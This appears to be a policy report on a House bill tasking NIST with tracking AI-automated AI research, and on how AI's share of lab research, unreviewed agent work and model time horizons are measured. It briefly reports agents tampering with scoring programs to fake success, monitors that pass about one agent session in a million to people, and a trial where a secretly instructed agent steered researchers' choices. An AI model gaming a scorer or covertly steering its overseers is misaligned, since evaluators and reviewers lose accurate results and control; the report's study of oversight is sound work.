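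| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Put NIST's AI testing centre into law | 29–0 |
| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Have NIST improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use | 34–1 |

Seven of the ten would give work to NIST, and much of that work is voluntary guidance or measurement. H.R. 10180 would have looked at home in this list. It missed the June session simply because Whitesides introduced it two months later. (The bill on AI failures, incidentally, is a much closer match to the Hugging Face incident than H.R. 10180 is.)

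The committee was less comfortable with new spending. Members withdrew amendments that would have authorized more money for the testing centre, and the two amendments that lost recorded votes both concerned additional National Science Foundation programs. H.R. 10180 authorizes no money, which helps its chances of approval but means the bill gives NIST no new funding for the work.

A bill approved in committee is still a long way from becoming law. The House and Senate would both have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. Ballotpedia's *George Whitesides* gives January 3, 2027, as the end of his current term. The 119th Congress ends the same day, and every unfinished bill lapses with it. In early December the sponsors had less than a month left.

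The usual shortcut for a small bill is to attach it to a large one that Congress feels it has to pass, often the annual defence authorization bill. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act inside the defence bill for fiscal 2021, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*. That act created section 22A, which H.R. 10180 would amend. This is a good precedent, and a four-page bill with no stated cost would be easy to fit in. But the leaders negotiating a defence bill would have to agree, and they have little reason to make room for a bill with one cosponsor and no committee approval.

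The bill could also pass as part of H.R. 9363, which already includes Whitesides's language on trends. Members would only have to add the conditions on testing agreements. But H.R. 9363 faces the same January deadline.

### Another try in the next Congress

If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it under a new number, but it would start from the beginning. Reintroduction can take a while even for a bill with more support. A Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which also concerned NIST's AI centre, in 2024. Its sponsors didn't introduce a new version until February 2026, more than a year into the current Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. H.R. 10180 would lose less by starting over, because it has only been referred to committee.

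Both sponsors will return to the next Congress. Whitesides led by 63% to 37% on election night, according to *Whitesides claims win; Assembly race still being tallied* (Smith, 2026). Harrigan narrowly beat the Democrat, Ashley Bell, who conceded after a recount. The official count was 146,589 votes to 144,073 (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest*, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, who wants to put CAISI into law, also won a close race, according to *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (L.A. Times, 2026).

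On October 22, the same two sponsors introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting AI models from foreign exploitation and for using AI to defend critical infrastructure. That bill went to the same committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The Democratic takeover helps Whitesides, whose party will run the committee and decide which bills it considers. Burns reports in *Murphy gets narrow win; Davis holds on to seat* that within days of the election Democrats had won at least 253 of the 435 House seats, with 25 races still open. But a majority that large may want more than a voluntary scheme, as Gottheimer's call for mandatory rules suggests. The bill could then become a small part of a much larger one, or seem too weak to pursue.

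Some people outside Congress doubt that the ordinary committees should handle this issue. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a special committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

On November 19, Whitesides launched a group that could push for the bill, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. A caucus is an informal group of members and can't approve legislation. This one plans to draft proposals, endorse existing bipartisan bills, and have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious AI incidents. It also promises to keep congressional offices informed, campaign publicly for AI safety, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, according to Whitesides' office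 in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

The caucus started with 29 members (21 Democrats and eight Republicans). Harrigan and Obernolte both joined, and at least seven of the 29 offered amendments when the Science Committee met in June. If H.R. 10180 is reintroduced, it would be an obvious bill for caucus members to endorse. Even ten or fifteen cosponsors from the caucus would give it a much stronger position than it has had so far.

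## How much AI research is already done by AI, and how can that be measured?

Anthropic reports that AI now writes nearly all of its new code, and OpenAI reports that its agents finish almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People still choose most of the research directions and make the big decisions. The best outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

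What NIST could learn under the bill depends heavily on how a company's use of AI in its own research is measured. For example, a lab can have AI write 90% of its code and still work only slightly faster than before.

### The share of code that AI writes

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic published this figure, its best-known, in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

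The prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. It also doesn't give the share of Claude's code that went into use without a person editing it. Anthropic took the numbers from its own systems and warned that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a securities filing, so the figure deserves more trust than one in a blog post. But it also helps advertise Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic sells.

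The share of code written by AI depends on which code a company counts. Anthropic's June figure of more than 80% covered code merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The share was already above 90% with scripts and experimental code included, according to The Decoder. By November, the share of merged code had also passed 90% (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*), so it did rise after June. Comparing the June figure for merged code with an autumn figure that included scripts and experimental code would overstate the increase.

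Google's figure is lower, with AI generating 50% of new code, according to company data cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). It is also harder to use because it covers the whole company, presumably including engineers who maintain products like Search and Maps. Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models, doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for its own research.

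The share of code written by AI is a good measure of how widely engineers have adopted AI, but it doesn't show who decided what the code should do or whether the code was useful. It is also close to its ceiling, and a lab at 95% could stop supervising its agents altogether next year without changing that figure.

Code volume has no upper limit as a measure, but it favors long-winded code, since an agent that solves a problem in 500 lines adds more to the total than one that solves it in 50. OpenAI has cautioned that more lines of code do not necessarily mean research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

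### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic tried to get closer to the real question in September, when it published estimates of how independently Claude worked. It used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). The two levels that matter most at present are these, as Pistillo and colleagues describe them:

- **Level 3, "AI collaborates".** Agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together.
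- **Level 4, "AI leads".** Agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the results.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that no part of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

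Suppose an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps failing. Claude is leading if it searches the logs, tests several explanations and proposes a repair, whereas the two are collaborating if the engineer picks each test and Claude only runs it. Many real sessions fall in between and require judgment, which Anthropic left to its own models. This makes it practical to rate a huge amount of work, but a model may rate work by similar models too generously. A new judge model could also score the same session differently from an old one, creating a false trend. NIST would want to know how often human raters agreed with the models, and whether Anthropic used the same judge throughout.

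This measure captures much more than the share of code written by AI, because it covers directing the work as well as writing the code. But a company could raise it by telling engineers to give vaguer instructions, even if the results got worse.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Suppose two labs each have 100 research projects of equal size. In one lab, agents lead a tenth of the tasks in every project. In the other, agents lead every task in ten projects and none in the rest. Both labs would report 10%, but only the second has projects in which people lead no tasks. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research that AI leads from start to finish. That seems sensible, and a company that can calculate the average should already have most of the data.

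### How much agents work, and how often they succeed

OpenAI measures its agents' work in "agent-workdays", each equal to eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By OpenAI's November report, the figure was 5.7. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

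The value of Anthropic's internal Claude use at customer prices overtook the company's monthly personnel costs (excluding stock-based pay) in April and rose more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

Companies already keep records of computing use, so these numbers are easy to produce and fairly easy to check. But they count wasted work, so an agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds a full workday. The comparison with human hours is also losing some of its meaning. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that one person, reading full-time, would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what the agents wrote.

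OpenAI's success rates, which estimate how often agents complete real research tasks on their own, are more useful. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary a lot between types of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

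| Type of task | Agents succeed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could fall even while AI does more of the research. Some tasks counted as successes may also need fixing later. Work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

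None of these figures measures where the ideas come from. OpenAI asked its specialists about the main ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited all of them to people. Some who work on the initial training had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. These are only a few recollections, but they suggest that AI's share of the ideas is much lower than its share of the code.

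### The share of work that nobody reviews

The share of unreviewed work is the easiest figure to get wrong. Northlake, the invented company, could report between 15% and about 42% of its code as unreviewed, and the range is wider if experiments also count.

Suppose a lab merges 1,000 code changes in a month, and AI writes 900 of them. Engineers review 700 of those 900, and the other 200 go in with no human review. The lab can truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of its changes, or that 20% of its changes were written by AI and not reviewed by anyone. If the lab also runs 10,000 experiments that month, and agents launch 8,500 of them without anyone seeing the plans, it can also report that 85% of its experiments went ahead unreviewed.

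A lab would choose the 90% figure to impress investors or the 20% figure to look careful. The 85% figure might be the most important of the three, but no statistic about code would include it.

The 85% also depends on what "without human review" means. If a researcher reads a table of all 10,000 results at the end of the month and that counts as review, the unreviewed share falls to zero. If review requires reading an experiment's code, the share could be higher than 85%, because researchers may not have read the code for the 1,500 they approved. The lab could also weight experiments by computing power, and report 10% if the 8,500 unreviewed ones used a tenth of the total.

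The real figures have the same problem. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent sessions a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these figures that people review at most about one session in a million. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, they put the share that monitors passed on for review at between 0.001% and 0.01%.

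Those numbers cover only dedicated safety review, not an engineer reading an agent's code before merging it, so they are less alarming than they sound. Anthropic also says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Both descriptions can be accurate, and under the bill Anthropic could base its estimate on either, unless NIST specified which kind of review it meant.

One workable definition of human review would require a person to look at the change itself, not just a summary, before it takes effect and while they can still stop it. That would settle most of the cases above. Token approval would still lower the unreviewed share, for example if an engineer approved 500 changes without thinking about them. Chan and colleagues note that companies may define human review as anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

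Even careful human review may be a weak check. In a recent trial described by Pistillo and colleagues, people making research decisions chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

It would be better to measure whether review works than to count approvals. Chan and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of AI-generated work and comparing the number of defects by how closely people had reviewed it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. The Transportation Security Administration already does this at airports by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed. Either method would take a company more effort than counting approvals, but an engineer who approved everything would do badly on it.

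### What the staff report

Surveys can cover the planning and thinking that software logs don't record. In a poll Anthropic published in June, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, according to The Next Web. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

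The second figure came partly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticized a staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

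People are poor judges of their own productivity. Chan and colleagues explain that a new tool can seem more helpful than it is, and that people who are used to a tool may stop noticing its benefit. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their survey answers. Respondents also have an incentive to give answers that make them look good, which probably leads them to report high productivity. Chan and colleagues expect that some researchers would also play down AI's part in important decisions.

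OpenAI surveyed 101 research staff on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A question about losing colleagues is harder to answer carelessly, but the trade was hypothetical.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Automating part of a job speeds up only that part. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and the standard formula carries his name:

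speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. If AI takes over 26 hours of a 100-hour project and works ten times faster, those 26 hours shrink to 2.6. The other 74 hours stay the same, so the project now takes 76.6 hours, a speed-up of about 1.3 (100 / 76.6). If AI takes over 90 hours instead, they shrink to 9, the project takes 19 hours and the speed-up is about 5.3.

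| Share of working time automated (p) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The last column shows how much the remaining human work limits the speedup. If AI does 26% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI would not make the project one and a half times as fast. The gains become large only when little human work is left, which gives companies a strong reason to automate the last few steps. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions already spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

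The published figures can't go straight into the formula, because neither the 26% of work that Claude leads nor the 90% of code that it writes is a share of working time. Suppose researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now does 90% of that work ten times faster. Then p is only 27%, and the speed-up is again about 1.3. A lab where AI writes 90% of the code could therefore be working only about 30% faster.

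The formula also gives a rough check on the staff surveys. For people to become 12 times as productive, AI would have to take over the work that used to fill about 92% of their time, even if it did that work instantly. METR heard at Anthropic that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, which makes such a high share hard to believe. Staff may be counting extra work that they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

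To use the formula properly, a company would need to know how its researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that would record this automatically, with separate categories for tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's work. If researchers moved from doing the work to directing and checking it, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would raise privacy concerns because it would have to monitor people's screens, though NIST could ask for the averages without seeing anyone's records.

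### Where the formula breaks down

The biggest omission is computing power. An experiment that needs 1,000 chips for three days will take three days however quickly an agent wrote the code. If a lab's chips are already busy, faster researchers only make the queue longer. OpenAI has said that computing power is a possible constraint and could become more important as others ease. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that there would probably be less progress than there is today if all the most brilliant people in the world worked at one frontier company but had a hundredth of the computing power.

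This is a good reason to ask companies how they divide their computing power, another measure that Chan and colleagues recommend. A shift towards running agents would be a sign of automation. Anthropic can already do this sort of accounting. It reported that about 6% of its research computing in one week in July went to safety work, and that the share was 12% for research carried out by AI.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they do more of whatever has become easier. A researcher who used to test the three most promising ideas may now test thirty, and the other 27 are probably worse. In June, when Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that the speed-up in research could be much smaller, because other work could be the bottleneck. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the modelling.

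Other omissions make the formula underestimate the speedup. It treats the work as a sequence, but a person can direct one agent while others work. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. AI might also improve the work people still do, for example by suggesting a better experiment, which would speed up the whole project in a way that p and s do not capture.

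Knowing how much faster researchers work is not enough to know how much faster AI improves. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about 40 times. The estimates differ mostly because of different assumptions about how far labour can make up for scarce computing power.

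### Measuring the speed-up directly

METR avoided much of this by looking at results. From mid-August to late October 2026, it had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It compared how quickly the models' benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged the overall speedup to be a factor of about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

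METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. The result fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's, because progress had roughly doubled when staff were reporting a factor of 12, well below 40. This is only weak support, since METR puts little weight on the factor of 12.

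The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. A company could also raise its score by training models on similar tasks. Infobae reports that METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

Most readers can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government evaluator that can protect confidential information.

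Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's own benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods and models. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The case for a doubling therefore depends on one company, and partly on unreleased models.

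The main drawback of measuring results is the delay. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), and METR later concluded that the report's public version had understated it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognize a sharp acceleration only afterward, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). Usage measures are cruder, but a company can update them every week.

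The bill is better suited to collecting data on how much AI is used in research than estimates of how much AI speeds research up, because its disclosure term does not clearly cover such estimates. NIST would need the developer to agree to more than the bill requires if it wanted to include unreleased models in its own estimate, as METR did.

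## Can a test show whether a model can do AI research by itself?

A test can show quite well whether a model can carry out a research task that somebody else has chosen, if the result can be scored clearly. The best public models now succeed about half the time on such tasks when the work would take a skilled person 27 hours, according to METR's latest report on the subject, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has a reliable test of whether a model can choose what to research. The attempts so far suggest that models are still worse at this than experienced researchers, but those attempts are small and noisy.

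The bill would let NIST use either kind of test. NIST would probably start with tasks that are easy to score, because good ones already exist.

### How a test is built

A test of AI research ability needs a task, a set amount of time and computing power, a set of tools the model can use, a measure of how well people do the same task, and a way to score the answer. For example, in an April 2026 trial described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had copies of Claude work on the open research problem of how people could supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

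The task was a small version of that problem. A weaker AI model trains a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the stronger model do better than its teacher. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "ceiling" is the stronger model's accuracy after learning from correct answers, and "result" is its accuracy after learning from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the stronger model to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 50%.

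*Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours and used $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. With the invented accuracies above, the human researchers would have brought the stronger model to 64.6%, and the Claude copies would have brought it to 79.4%.

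This is a striking result, but the "4x" in the headline is 97 divided by 23, and it doesn't mean that Claude is four times as good at research. Anthropic picked the problem and supplied a score that a computer can calculate, which much of AI research lacks. With such a score, an agent can try many ideas and keep only those that raise it.

Whether AI agents or people score higher on a test can depend on the time limit. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven research engineering tasks, compared AI agents with human experts. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents, so the two-hour result alone would have been very misleading.

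OpenAI published two other early benchmarks. MLE-bench, from 2024, used 75 past data science competitions, and the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them. PaperBench, from 2025, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%, while researchers with PhD-level training scored 41% on a smaller set of papers.

All these results are out of date. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. RE-Bench tasks were designed to take about eight hours, well within the range current models can manage.

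### METR's test from start to finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The human time measures how hard the tasks are, and the AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

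METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it made the estimate before its November update. METR used more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

1. **Timing people.** METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.
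2. **Choosing tools.** METR connects the model to a "scaffold", software that lets it do things like run commands and see what happens. Staff try this out on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. **Running the tasks.** The agent attempts each task six times, from scratch, within a limit on time and on how much text it can process. That makes about 1,000 runs.
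4. **Checking for cheating.** An agent may find a way to get a high score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them.
5. **Fitting a curve.** METR estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it is 50%.

One way to write the curve is:

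chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 8 hours and b = 1 has a 50% chance of success on an eight-hour task (1 / (1 + 1)), 80% on a two-hour task (1 / (1 + 0.25)) and 20% on a 32-hour task (1 / (1 + 4)). Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, which is a more useful figure than the 50% horizon for anyone who needs reliable work.

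Results also vary a lot between tasks, which the curve doesn't show. METR estimated a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in August 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So an average of 50% can include kinds of work the model can't do at all.

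The people METR hires are new to each task. An employee who already knows the project would usually be faster, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to less than a day of that employee's work.

The whole process takes METR at least one or two weeks per model. NIST would need a developer to hand over a finished model at least that long before release, and longer if anything broke.

### METR's November results, and why measurement is getting harder

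Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. News reports such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) have rounded it up to a week, but 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days.

METR needed the new tasks because models were passing almost all of the old ones, and a test can't locate the point at which a model fails half the time if the model rarely fails. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but that was still too few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement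 "extremely noisy". By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more when there are so few hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

Timing people on longer tasks is also very expensive. Suppose NIST wanted 50 tasks of 27 hours each, had three people do every one, and paid $100 an hour. Those 4,050 hours of skilled work would cost $405,000, even if nobody gave up. Tasks ten times as long would cost about $4 million. To get around this, METR estimated most of the human times in the new set, as Faisal notes. This is reasonable, but people are often wrong about how long a project will take, and if the estimates were off by a factor of two, the horizon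 would be too.

The horizon also varies between kinds of software work. METR reported in April that AI agents could do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, such as rewriting a 16,000-line program. That task is unusually well specified, because the original program shows exactly what the new one should do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March essay by a METR staff member, cited similar examples and predicted that METR might struggle to create hard enough tasks through the end of the year. METR did extend its range, but mostly by estimating how long tasks would take people.

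Critics think the measure was weak from the start. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial and the sample of people too small and unrepresentative. METR itself had noted that, unlike real work, the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom limit resources. The essay *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range of the best models in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

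These flaws are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours, but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since they were there throughout and horizons still grew enormously on the same kinds of task. NIST could deal with gaming by writing its own tasks and keeping them secret.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen twice. The table shows what each would mean for the growth of time horizons.

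| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 131 days | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

If the latest trend continues, a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 will grow to about 86 hours in May 2027 and 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. Such trends don't always continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow during 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand one type of training, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026.

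If NIST tested a model in January and sent its assessment of trends to Congress in July, the best models by then could handle tasks about three times as long. An annual assessment would be off by a factor of ten by the time the next one came out. The bill sets no schedule, so NIST could update a short public table every month or two, which would be more useful than a long yearly report.

### Test tasks and real research

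Companies have started to publish results for models on tasks from their own staff's work, and models do much worse on these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares 80% time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with those that METR's trend implies. Faisal reports that Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 to 41 times as long.

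OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to the geometric midpoints of those ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This rough check agrees with Naam's estimate. But the gap at 50% is about twelvefold (2.2 hours on OpenAI's real work against 27 hours on METR's tasks), much smaller than the one Naam emphasizes.

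Part of that gap must come from the tasks. Staff know things about a project that they never write down, and they may give agents only work they don't expect to be simple. A test at NIST would also miss this unwritten knowledge, since its tasks would have to be self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that the model could replace a researcher. The two curves could still move together, so a rising score would be informative even if the number of hours was much too high.

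According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the recent speed-up in AI capabilities may not extend to work where correctness is hard to verify. Developers can train models by rewarding correct answers, and this works best in programming and mathematics.

### Can a test measure research judgment?

METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

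There were only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is much harder to study "and especially to quantify".

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests more systematically whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, working from questions taken mostly from real proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and which the researchers were strongly confident about.

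A model reads a pair of proposals and picks the better one. Guessing would match the researchers' choice 50% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although both were among the best models at general agent work.

Skill at coding and other agent work therefore doesn't seem to give a model research judgment. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

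TASTE is too small to support firm conclusions. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's overall score is at the edge of that range, and almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested fell inside it.

The human standard is also unreliable. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only confident judgments, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues had dropped the close calls. The final test therefore covers decisions that experts find easy. Important research decisions are often the ones experts disagree about, and nobody can score those until years later. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

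*rTaste*, an October 2026 paper on early-stage research judgment, cites several similar tests from the same year, including TasteVal and SoundnessBench. NIST will have more tests to choose from by the time any version of the bill passes.

Poor judgment may also matter less than it seems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten safety problems that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. When experiments need little computing power and are easy to score, an agent can make up for poor judgment by trying more ideas. Judgment matters most when an experiment uses thousands of chips for weeks, because even a large laboratory can run only a few experiments of that size.

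### Scores that are too low or too high

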